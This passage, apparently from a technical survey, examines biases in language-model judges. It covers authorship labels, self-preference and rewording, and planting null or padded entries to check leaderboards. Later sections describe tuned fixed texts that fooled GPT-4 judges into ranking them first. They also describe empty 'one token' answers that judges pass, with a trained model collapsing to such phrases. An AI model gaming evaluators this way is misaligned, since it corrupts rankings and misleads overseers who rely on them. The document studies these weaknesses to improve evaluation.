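| Chae and colleagues, story selections | "your own" or "another language model" | Yes | Score, 1–7 | +0.43 points |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | The same | Yes | Score, 1–10 | +0.20 points |
| Saraf and colleagues | Model names | Yes | Vote for the best of three | Mixed with reputation |
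| Popov, model-written texts | Model names in a file name | Yes | Score, 0–10 | +0.02 to +0.16 points |
| Ansari and colleagues | Model names | No | Ranking of eight | −0.09 places |

The ranking format and the lack of false names therefore look like minor reasons for the small medical result. The amount of text probably matters more, since the effect of "your own" shrank when the judges had whole proposals to read. The wording may matter too, because "your own" is unambiguous, while a model that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to know that this is its own name. An experimenter could settle the question by putting both kinds of label, true and false, on the same medical answers.

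### Small averages can hide large effects

In Popov's first experiment, each judge scored four documents he had written himself, 152 times each under each of six file names. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a document 0.10 points less when it had Claude's name than when it had a rival model's name. This average is misleading because the effect varied by document. The difference was −0.56 on a book extract, −0.49 on an article about chess and +0.75 on a model answer to an economics exam. With so many scores for each combination, these differences are too large to be noise.

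Testing only the exam answer would have shown strong self-preference, while testing only the book extract would have shown the opposite. The 90 model-written texts confirmed that the effect of a label varied beyond the four documents. For GPT and Gemini, about 63% of the variation due to labels was the same from text to text. For Claude it was 18%, so most of a label's effect depended on the document. Experimenters should test labels on many different questions and report how much the effect varies between them.

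The name's effect can also depend on how it reaches the judge. In a check on the exam answer, Popov sent the text and file name to Claude through an outside service, and Claude's name raised the score by 0.69 points. The name raised it by 0.01 when he pasted the same text into Anthropic's own tools, and lowered it by 0.28 when he uploaded the text as a file. The check covered only one document and one judge, but an organiser should run the label test through the same software as the ranking.

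### Labels that name a person, an expert or a date

Judges react more strongly to being told that a person wrote something. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 13 models and 556 people chose the version that better matched the intended style, with no authorship labels, true labels or reversed labels.

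| Chose GPT-4's version | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

All 13 models preferred whatever was labelled as human-written, and the label affected each model more than it affected people on average. The effect was about as large when the original, uneven labels (a celebrated author's name and "AI-generated") were replaced with the plain "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and when the AI was described as "award-winning".

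A rise from 49.4% to 64.1% is a gain of about 0.6 on the Bradley–Terry scale, nearly twice the gap between the first and twentieth models on Arena in early 2026. Literary pastiche is very different from the questions on Arena, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. In a ranking of models, the human label matters mainly if the organiser includes human answers for comparison, or if a participant can pass its answers off to the judge as human work.

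An expert label has a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and added a sentence about the origin of each answer. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as coming from an "expert" and the second from an "unknown source", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates mattered more. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Labelling one answer "human" and the other "language model" shifted its choices by only 4 points on these questions, which could be chance with 100 pairs, but by 16 points on creative stories.

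*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and more labels. The largest shift was 74 points, when Qwen3-235B compared stories labelled as the work of "educated" and "uneducated" authors. Changing the date labels on stories shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects in no consistent direction. All six judges are now old, and Popov's newer ones reacted less, scoring texts with a human name only about 0.12 points out of 10 higher than texts with a model's name.

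A ranking is supposed to measure the answers, but a judge that relies on such labels will favour models that already rank highly. A label is still evidence when the judge can't tell whether an answer is correct, and a person might reasonably trust a medical answer more because an expert wrote it. That doesn't justify relying on the label when the judge could have checked the answer. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e" altogether, while GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 64% of cases when it was labelled as human, against 29% when it was labelled correctly. People chose it less often under the human label, in 18% of cases against 39%.

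### Judges seldom mention the label

An organiser may not be able to detect label effects by reading the judges' explanations. In the two-judge experiment of 2025, no explanation from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label, even where the labels had changed the judges' choices. The explanations cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

The six-judge study found exceptions, but they do not make the explanations much more useful, because how often a judge mentions a label may not reflect how much that label affects its choices. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations on factual questions but in only 13% on stories, where this label affected its choices most. It also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, although that label hardly affected its choices.

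Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two texts, once with true labels and once with reversed ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. Noise can't explain most of these changes, because the overall shift towards the human label was 25.8 percentage points. This implies about 29% of choices moved towards the human label and about 3% moved away from it.

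The models' explanations changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented vocabulary in Queneau's science-fiction version when it was labelled as his, but found the same words excessive when it was labelled as AI-written. When a model discussed rule-following in both explanations, its argument favoured a different text after the swap in 30% of cases. When it discussed clarity in both, this happened in 9%. Each model chose before explaining, so its explanation may be weak evidence of how it decided, and only swapping the labels reveals their effect.

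### Named and blind peer ranking

For the peer ranking in *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them, and scored every answer from 1 to 10. They scored the answers once with names visible and once with names hidden, in random order both times. The researchers left out each model's scores for itself, so the difference between the two rounds measures how a model's peers react to its name. The medical study's measure subtracts this reputation effect. Visible names raised some models' scores and lowered others', which can change the ranking even if the average score stays the same.

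Even when the names were hidden, most models still scored their own answers higher than their peers did. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, blind peer scores also correlated much more strongly with the models' real accuracy (0.90) than blind self-scores did (0.54).

In a smaller study, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven models score three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without names. They report that names changed scores little on factual questions and more on political and other subjective ones. The evidence is thin because only three of the 36 combinations of judge, author and question type in their two main sets of results pass the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about two. None would pass after a standard correction for running 36 tests. It is also unclear whether names raised or lowered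 scores, because their formula subtracts the named score from the blind one, but they interpret a positive result as a rise when the name appears.

### What hiding the names fixes

Blind judging removes the label effects if the names are removed from everything the judge reads. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, the judges open the files that each agent produced, so the organisers replace the directory names with codes and delete model and company names from the agents' text. They also withhold the cost per token (a token is a short piece of text), because prices can identify the company.

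The organiser has to remove any statement about authorship as well as the true names, because a participant can write a false name into its answer or claim that a human expert checked it. The organiser can then label the answers neutrally, for example "A" and "B". Some answers need a name, such as when the question is about a particular model, and the organiser can drop those questions or count them separately.

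Hiding names is easy and stops false labels and reputation from affecting the ranking, but it does little about self-preference. In the medical study, judges ranked their own answers 1.24 places too high without seeing any names, apparently because they responded to something in the answers, such as style or a shared opinion. An organiser can exclude a judge's verdicts on its own answers, as Margalit and colleagues did. That may not be enough, since the medical judges favoured the two models from their own company by 1.27 places on average. But this average includes their own answers, so it does not show how much they favoured the company's other model.

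## Testing whether rewording hides the author from the judge

If the medical judges favoured their own unlabelled answers because of the wording, an organiser could weaken that preference by rewording them. To test this, an experimenter rewords an answer without changing its meaning, then checks whether the model that wrote it becomes worse at recognising it and less likely to favour it.

Favour is hard to distinguish from ordinary error. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one may be favouring its own work, or it may be unable to identify the right answer, which is presumably why it got the question wrong.

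### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summaries alongside those by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries increased linearly with their ability to recognise them.

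They acknowledge that this correlation does not prove causation. They also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and those models fell on the same line, which makes it less likely that training itself produced the link. But a model that has learned to pick its own summary when asked who wrote it might also pick it when asked which summary is better, and training on vowel counting would not reveal that.

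Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested that judges may favour their own answers without recognising them, because they favour text with low *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, since they use words it was likely to write. They tested six open models on answers from Chatbot Arena. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than human voters did. At equal perplexity, those four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers.

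Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference in their study. GPT-4 picked the same answer as people 94.5% of the time when people had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. The researchers measure its bias as the difference, 0.52.

This measure can show a large bias in a judge that has none. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons. Suppose it was better in 95%, and people voted for the worse answer 8% of the time. Most votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes. A judge that was always right would agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 and 38% of the votes against it. The measure would count the difference, 0.62, as bias.

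Chae and colleagues doubt the familiarity explanation because judges did not reliably favour their own selections of story ingredients, which should have been the most familiar to them. But the experiment may be a weak test of familiar wording, since all the selections drew their sentences from the same pool.

### Changing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng tested the recognition explanation on questions with known answers. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to the much larger DeepSeek-V3, answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words, giving an option and a short reason each time. The models then judged pairs of answers in both orders, with the passage in view. The researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order, and pairs where both answers were right or both wrong.

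They concentrated on what they call harmful cases, in which the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, so a vote for itself was certainly a mistake. The three larger models made this mistake more often than their general accuracy would suggest. As a judge, DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73% against the other models, compared with 66% according to the answer key. The two small models underrated themselves.

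In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Across the harmful cases, identifying an answer as its own and voting for it had a correlation of 0.63 (1 would be a perfect match). They then had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, leaving alone any word that appeared in the question. Recognition fell, and the judges chose the correct rival answer more often. Four further judges gave the same pattern:

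| Judge | Chose the correct rival, original | Chose the correct rival, two words changed | Recognised its own answer, original | Recognised its own answer, two words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The sizes of the changes fit the recognition explanation less well than their direction does. Mistral's verdicts improved most, by almost 7 points, although it had hardly ever recognised its own answers before the rewording. The recognition figures cover all the questions and the verdicts cover only the harmful cases, so the two need not match closely. Still, if judges favoured their own answers because they recognised them, one would expect the biggest improvement in a judge that had recognised them more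 often before the rewording.

Clumsy synonyms could also have made the judge's answer worse, which would make it lose more often whoever wrote it. To check this, Mahbub and Feng had other models judge the same edited answers, and these models changed their preferences much less than the model that wrote the answers. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after editing, with five people judging each pair, and found no visible difference in quality.

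The human study addresses the worry about quality, but the third-party comparison leaves another possibility open. In a harmful case, the judge has already answered the question wrong, while a third-party judge may well know the answer. An unsure judge might react more to any small edit, including one to another model's answer.

Hiding the author makes a judge less accurate when its own answer is the correct one. Even with those cases included, the edits raised overall accuracy for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. But they lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with a marked tendency to favor its own wrong answers.

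Mahbub and Feng repeated the test on code with two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B. Another model rewrote each judge's faulty program in a different style without changing the comments, and they kept only rewrites that gave the same outputs on every test. After the rewriting, Llama-3.1 chose the correct program more often against three of its six rivals and equally often against the other three. Llama-3.3 improved against five of its six, most of all against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where its accuracy rose from 23% to 55%. Its recognition of its own code in those comparisons barely changed (from 13.6% to 14.3%), so again the verdicts improved without a matching loss of recognition. Some of these percentages are probably based on fewer than ten programs.

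Even a perfect match between the two would not have ruled out familiarity. The researchers chose synonym swaps because some methods for detecting machine-written text rely on small edits sharply raising a model's perplexity on its own writing. The swap therefore makes an answer less familiar as well as less recognisable.

### Why paraphrasing brought the favour back

Mahbub and Feng also had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judge then recognized its own answer more often, and voted for it more often when it was wrong. This is surprising, because changing two words had helped, and removing all the differences in style should have helped more.

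Mahbub and Feng attribute this to what they call shared belief. They argue that the two answers still chose different options, so with no difference in style left, the judge picked the answer it agreed with, and it tended to agree with the option it had chosen itself. Paraphrasing might also have weakened the rival's reasoning, especially when the judge was restating an argument for an option it had rejected. The human study of synonym swaps can't rule that out.

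Shared belief also makes the correlation of 0.63 harder to interpret. A judge that would choose B itself might mark the response choosing B as correct and also guess that it wrote that response. The two judgments would then agree even if style had no effect on either.

To test style against belief, the researchers paired the judge's original, wrong option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's option, apparently following their own style over their own belief. The two weaker judges became more likely to stick with their original option.

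A simpler reading of the crossed test is that strong models write better arguments. The correct option should then gain votes when a strong judge argues for it and a weaker rival argues for the wrong one, and the wrong option should gain votes when a weak judge reads a stronger rival's argument for it. Both results would follow even if no judge recognised or preferred its own style. The paper acknowledges that it did not control for persuasiveness. A cleaner test would have one model write two reasons for the same option and another model restyle one of them to resemble the judge's writing.

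Conversations offer another check. A longer text contains more clues to its author, so if judges were picking up those clues, they might overrate their own work more as a conversation got longer. Ansari and colleagues had their eight medical judges rank simulated consultations cut off after two, four, six or eight turns. The judges ranked their own consultations between 0.53 and 0.62 places too high, about half as much as with single answers, and this did not clearly change with length.

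### Comparing the judge's own mistakes with other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most votes for a judge's own wrong answers have little to do with authorship. Their argument starts from three quantities, all measured on comparisons between the judge's own answers and a rival's:

- *Acc* is the share of questions on which the judge's answer really is better.
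- *LSP*, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is better.
- *ILSP*, illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is worse.

The judge's overall probability of choosing itself is

SP = Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP

A judge that was always right would choose itself exactly as often as its answer was better, so SP would equal Acc. Bias is the excess over that:

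Bias = SP − Acc = Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc

Collecting the two terms that contain LSP and Acc gives

Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The first part is credit the judge takes for worse answers, and the second is credit it fails to take for better ones. Suppose the judge's answer is better on 60% of questions, ILSP is 0.45 and LSP is 0.85. Then

Bias = 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09

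The judge gives itself 69% of the verdicts and deserves 60%.

A judge can have a positive bias without favouring its own answers. A judge that chooses at random has an ILSP and an LSP of 0.5. If its own answers are better on only 30% of questions, its bias is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20, more than twice that of the judge in the example.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control. For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than the rival's, they find another model's answer that was also worse, and ask the judge to compare it with the rival's. The question is just as hard for the judge, but neither answer is its own. If the judge in the example picks the other model's wrong answer with probability 0.40, then only 0.05 of its ILSP of 0.45 is due to the answer being its own. Without that 0.05, its bias would still be 0.4 × 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.07.

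They applied the control to four earlier experiments, using 16 models and more than 37,000 comparisons. The first two were Panickssery and colleagues' experiment with news summaries and Mahbub and Feng's with reading questions. The third, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025), used mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. The fourth, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), used open-ended tasks, with the majority verdict of three other models as the standard. About half of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

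| Task | Judge | Backed its own worse answer | Backed other models' worse answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Reading questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Reading questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
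| Mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| News summaries (XSUM) | GPT-4 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On the reading questions, the results with the control match Mahbub and Feng's findings about which judges favour themselves. They had already found that the two small models did not. Llama 4 Scout, one of their three larger judges, still favours itself after the correction, though by much less than one would infer from its 35%. Roytburg and colleagues did not re-test the other two larger judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

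The control can also change which judge looks worst. On the coding task, Qwen2.5-72B backed its own faulty programs only 26% of the time, less often than most other judges did. But it backed other models' faulty programs even less often, and the 10-point gap was the largest of any judge on that task.

The GPT-4 result is less persuasive because the other summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. Those summaries had lost to the rival's summary, but they may still have been better than GPT-4's, in which case GPT-4 was right to back them more often. Matching answers by whether they lost works best when each answer is either right or wrong.

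### What the 89.6% measures

Roytburg and colleagues describe their main figure, 89.6%, differently across the paper. In the abstract, they say that removing a confound "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%". In the introduction, they say that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and in the conclusion, that only 10.4% of the bias exceeds the control.

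The figure matches the plain average of the percentage falls in ILSP across 50 combinations of judge and task, which is 89.6%. The researchers calculate each fall by subtracting the probability that the judge backs another model's worse answer. Including the four omitted combinations on news summaries would raise the average to about 93%. Each combination counts equally, whether it rests on 20 questions or more than 2,000. A judge that backs other models' mistakes more readily than its own counts as a fall of more than 100%, and capping those cases at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

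So the 89.6% refers to votes for the judge's own worse answers, not to the share of Bias that disappears or the share of judges that are unbiased. In the worked example, ILSP falls by 89%, from 0.45 to 0.05, yet the judge is still an eighth more likely to back a wrong answer when the answer is its own (0.45 against 0.40). For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, the fall is 69%, although the judge backed its own wrong answers in 62% of cases and other models' in 43%. The difference in percentage points is a better guide to how self-preference affects a ranking.

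Some of the remaining difference could still arise because the judge agrees with its own answer's conclusion. If the correct option is A, but the judge chose B and the other model chose C, the judge may prefer its own answer because it thinks B is right. An additional check in the paper controls for this by comparing the judge's wrong answers only with answers that reached the same wrong conclusion. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, three of the eleven judges still favoured their own version: Llama-3.3-70B by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. The other eight did not. This result, which comes from large models, is probably the best evidence in either paper that some judges favour their own wording or reasoning, not just their own conclusions.

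The control also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy, which is to ask the judge to reason before its verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* reported that this reduced self-preference, but results were mixed with the control in place. Reasoning reduced the difference for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU from 23 points to 10 and raised it for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics from −3 to 18.

### Twenty models on answers of equal quality

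Most open-ended questions have no answer key, so an experimenter can't collect wrong answers to compare. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses answers of equal quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

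Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they had it judge equal pairs by other models and counted how often it chose one answer, designated beforehand, both times. Then

self-preference = (share of pairs in which its own answer won both times) − (share in which the designated answer won both times)

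LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest result, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it was much more likely to reject its own answers than to choose them. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had results close to zero.

Yang and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven of the 20 models were poor judges in general, picking the better answer less than 80% of the time. Being good at telling strong answers from weak ones did not predict a small bias. Among the other 13 models, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08, and three had a bias no larger than that in either direction.

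The effect sizes are uncertain for two reasons. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than the 0.25 that separates "equal" from "unequal". Three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels 80% of the time on deliberately difficult pairs, so some of the answers labelled equal were probably unequal.

The baseline also fails to remove a judge's general tastes in style and length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Each answer in a baseline pair is equally likely to be the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, which corrects only for position bias. A judge that favours long answers and writes long answers would get a positive score even if it favoured everyone's long answers equally.

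For the same reason, Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative result might mean it prefers a style unlike its own. Both Claude models in the medical study favoured their own answers, but those models were newer, and the study used different questions and outside judges. An organiser should therefore test the exact model that will judge, on the kind of question the ranking uses.

Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy on four of the models that favoured themselves. The judge chose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of giving one overall verdict, and the majority decided the result. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 70%, so the average fall for the other three must have been below 20%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

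### What a tester should now measure

None of these experiments combines rewording with the judge's reaction to someone else's identical mistake, and a tester needs both. The test starts with questions that the judge got wrong and a rival got right. For each one, the tester finds another model's answer with the same wrong conclusion. The judge compares each wrong answer with the rival's correct one, in both orders, before and after a model outside the ranking has reworded the wrong answer. If s is the average probability that the judge backs a wrong answer, then

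self-favour = s(own) − s(other)

hiding effect = (self-favour before rewording) − (self-favour after rewording)

Suppose the judge backs its own wrong answers with probability 0.45 before rewording and 0.39 after, and the other model's wrong answers with probability 0.40 before and 0.38 after. Self-favour, the difference between the two, falls from 0.05 to 0.01, so the hiding effect is 0.04. A tester who looked only at the judge's own answers would have measured the hiding effect as 0.06, including 0.02 that was an ordinary reaction to edited text.

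The tester should run the same comparison on questions that the judge got right, because a disguise that also makes the judge get those wrong may not be worth using. The tester should measure recognition with a separate prompt about two answers that reach the same conclusion, so that the judge can't identify its own answer by picking the one it agrees with. Recording the judge's perplexities, if they are available, would help to separate recognition from familiarity. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates a separate bias, favour towards other models from the same company, by never letting a judge score its own answers.

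Testing a good judge this way takes many questions because it makes few mistakes. If self-favour varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.35, an 80% chance of detecting an average of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance threshold requires about 385 questions that the judge got wrong. A judge that answers 90% of questions correctly would have to attempt at least 3,850 to make that many mistakes. On the mathematics questions, Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 usable mistakes from Qwen2.5-72B, enough to detect its 20-point difference but not a much smaller one.

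On questions without an answer key, the tester can compare a judge's verdict on its own answer with other judges' verdicts on the same answer, as Ansari and colleagues did. But this comparison doesn't show whether the judge favours its answer for its style or its content. A model that ranks one treatment best will recommend it as a participant and reward it as a judge, and rewording that preserves the meaning can't hide the recommendation.

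## Entering answers that are empty or padded by repetition

Tests of self-preference are hard to interpret because the tester rarely knows how good each answer is. An organiser can avoid this by planting a participant whose answers are worthless, such as one that returns a blank for every question. This participant should rank last. If it finishes higher, something in the procedure has failed, and the organiser can tell without human graders or an answer key. With m genuine participants, a planted one ranked r has beaten m + 1 − r of them, so if it comes sixth against ten genuine participants, it has beaten five.

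A participant that never answers should come last only if the ranking measures helpfulness or correctness. A judge that scores only for harm should give a blank answer full marks, and on a single medical question a blank may be better than an answer that gives the wrong dose. Over many questions, though, any participant worth ranking should do better than one that never answers.

The test can show that a procedure is flawed but not that it is sound, because a different worthless entry might do better. The organiser should report the null entry's win rate as well as its rank, because the entry could finish last and still win 15% of its comparisons, which would be a bad sign.

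Padding by repetition is a milder manipulation. A padded answer keeps the original's content, so it should rank level with the original or just below it.

### Saying the same thing twice

In the 2023 MT-Bench paper, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding any information, then put the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

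Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 28%. All three judges called a tie when the two answers were identical, so here too the results on identical text did not predict how a judge would treat reworded content.

It is hard to see how the repetition could have improved 21 of the 23 answers. The reworded items may have been clearer than the originals, but the originals were still there, so the reader had to go through everything twice.

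Newer judges differ in their response to padding. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* measured this in 2026 using pairs of answers, one an expanded version of the other. Two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured the expanded answer, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero is neutral. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04) and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer (−0.12). When the shorter answer had been truncated, so that the extra length was real content, all five models picked the longer answer in at least 88% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore distinguish filler from content, while the other three seem to have rewarded length either way. Repetition can even reduce an answer's votes, according to other work from 2026.

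### One fixed text at the top of a leaderboard

The best-known null entries come from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024), in which Zheng, Pang and colleagues (led by a different Zheng) entered them in three popular benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a participant's answers to 805 requests with answers by GPT-4. Arena-Hard-Auto does the same with 500 requests and an older version of GPT-4. MT-Bench scores each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4-1106-Preview, a version from November 2023, judged all three.

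The researchers first tried plain null entries as controls. These were fixed texts, written with ChatGPT's help, that asked for the win or claimed to meet every criterion. These worthless answers won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

The successful entries were also fixed texts, one for each benchmark, but their layout caused the judge to misidentify where the participant's answer ended and the rest of the prompt began. The researchers wrote a first version by hand, then improved it with an automated search, without using the benchmarks' own questions.

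| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, written by hand | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Fixed text, after the search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified model at the time | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6 | 8.96 |
| Best community submission | 78.5% | 77.6% | – | – |

The tuned text beat every genuine model on AlpacaEval's main measure and on MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard-Auto, it led the best genuine model by 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

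AlpacaEval's length correction inflated the null entry's win rate further, by almost 10 points for the tuned text and 17 for the handwritten one. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a participant would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This lowers the score of a participant that gains from writing at length and raises the score of one that writes briefly, as the null entry did. On Arena-Hard-Auto, it averaged 205 tokens, against 662 for the best model.

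These results came from the way the benchmark combined the participant's text with its own instructions. The controls show that GPT-4 did not prefer empty answers, and even a judge that is excellent at assessing answers could fail in the same way.

The handwritten text failed almost completely with two other judges, winning 2.9% of comparisons (length-controlled) with Llama-3-8B and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. The researchers suggest that these models are harder to mislead with a false structure because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. But the text won 95% with both judges once the search had tuned it to each one.

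The cheating text also worked when the researchers attached it to real answers from GPT-3.5, and those entries won more than 90% of comparisons under the Llama judges. This version is more worrying in practice because a simple count of identical answers would expose a participant that sent the same text 805 times, but not one that added the text to 805 different answers.

Two defences failed. An organiser might publish only a paraphrase of the judge's prompt and keep the real one private, but a text tuned on four paraphrases still had a win rate of 92.1% under the real prompt with Llama-3-8B as judge. The researchers also tried rejecting answers with high perplexity. They set the threshold just high enough to accept all the reference model's answers, and the handwritten text passed too. A stricter threshold can reject many honest answers. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues,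 2025) later tested a perplexity filter on translations. The filter cut the success of manipulations from about 60% to 28%, but it accepted only 43% of honest answers.

### Passing an answer that contains nothing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many model judges passed answers with no content, even though the judges had the correct answer to compare them with. They discovered the problem by accident while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model's replies shrank to phrases such as "Thought process:" because the judge kept marking them as correct.

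In the systematic test, a judge received a question, the reference answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response's final answer matched the reference. The responses were ten texts that contained no answer, so every pass was a false pass. They were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, two phrases that introduce reasoning, and the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from five sets, three of them mathematical, each with 933 to 6,000 questions.

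| Judge | False passes, average | False passes, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade and to reject openers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

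The paper reports an error rate of up to 35% for GPT-4o on punctuation alone. That figure (35.9% in the detailed results) is for a blank space on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On the same set, GPT-4o accepted a colon in 24.4% of cases. Its worst result there was 53.6%, for a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step.

Whether a judge accepts an empty answer can depend as much on the subject of the question as on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted a blank space as an answer to a set of general questions, but it did so on 57.7% of the high-school competition problems in MATH. An organiser who had tested it only on the general questions would have missed this weakness.

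A null entry with a high pass rate doesn't automatically overtake anyone, because the judge may be passing genuine participants' wrong answers too. Suppose the judge passes every correct answer and a share w of ordinary wrong ones. A participant that answers a share a of the questions correctly then has a pass rate of a + (1 − a)w. A null entry with pass rate k finishes above it if

k > a + (1 − a)w, or a < (k − w)/(1 − w)

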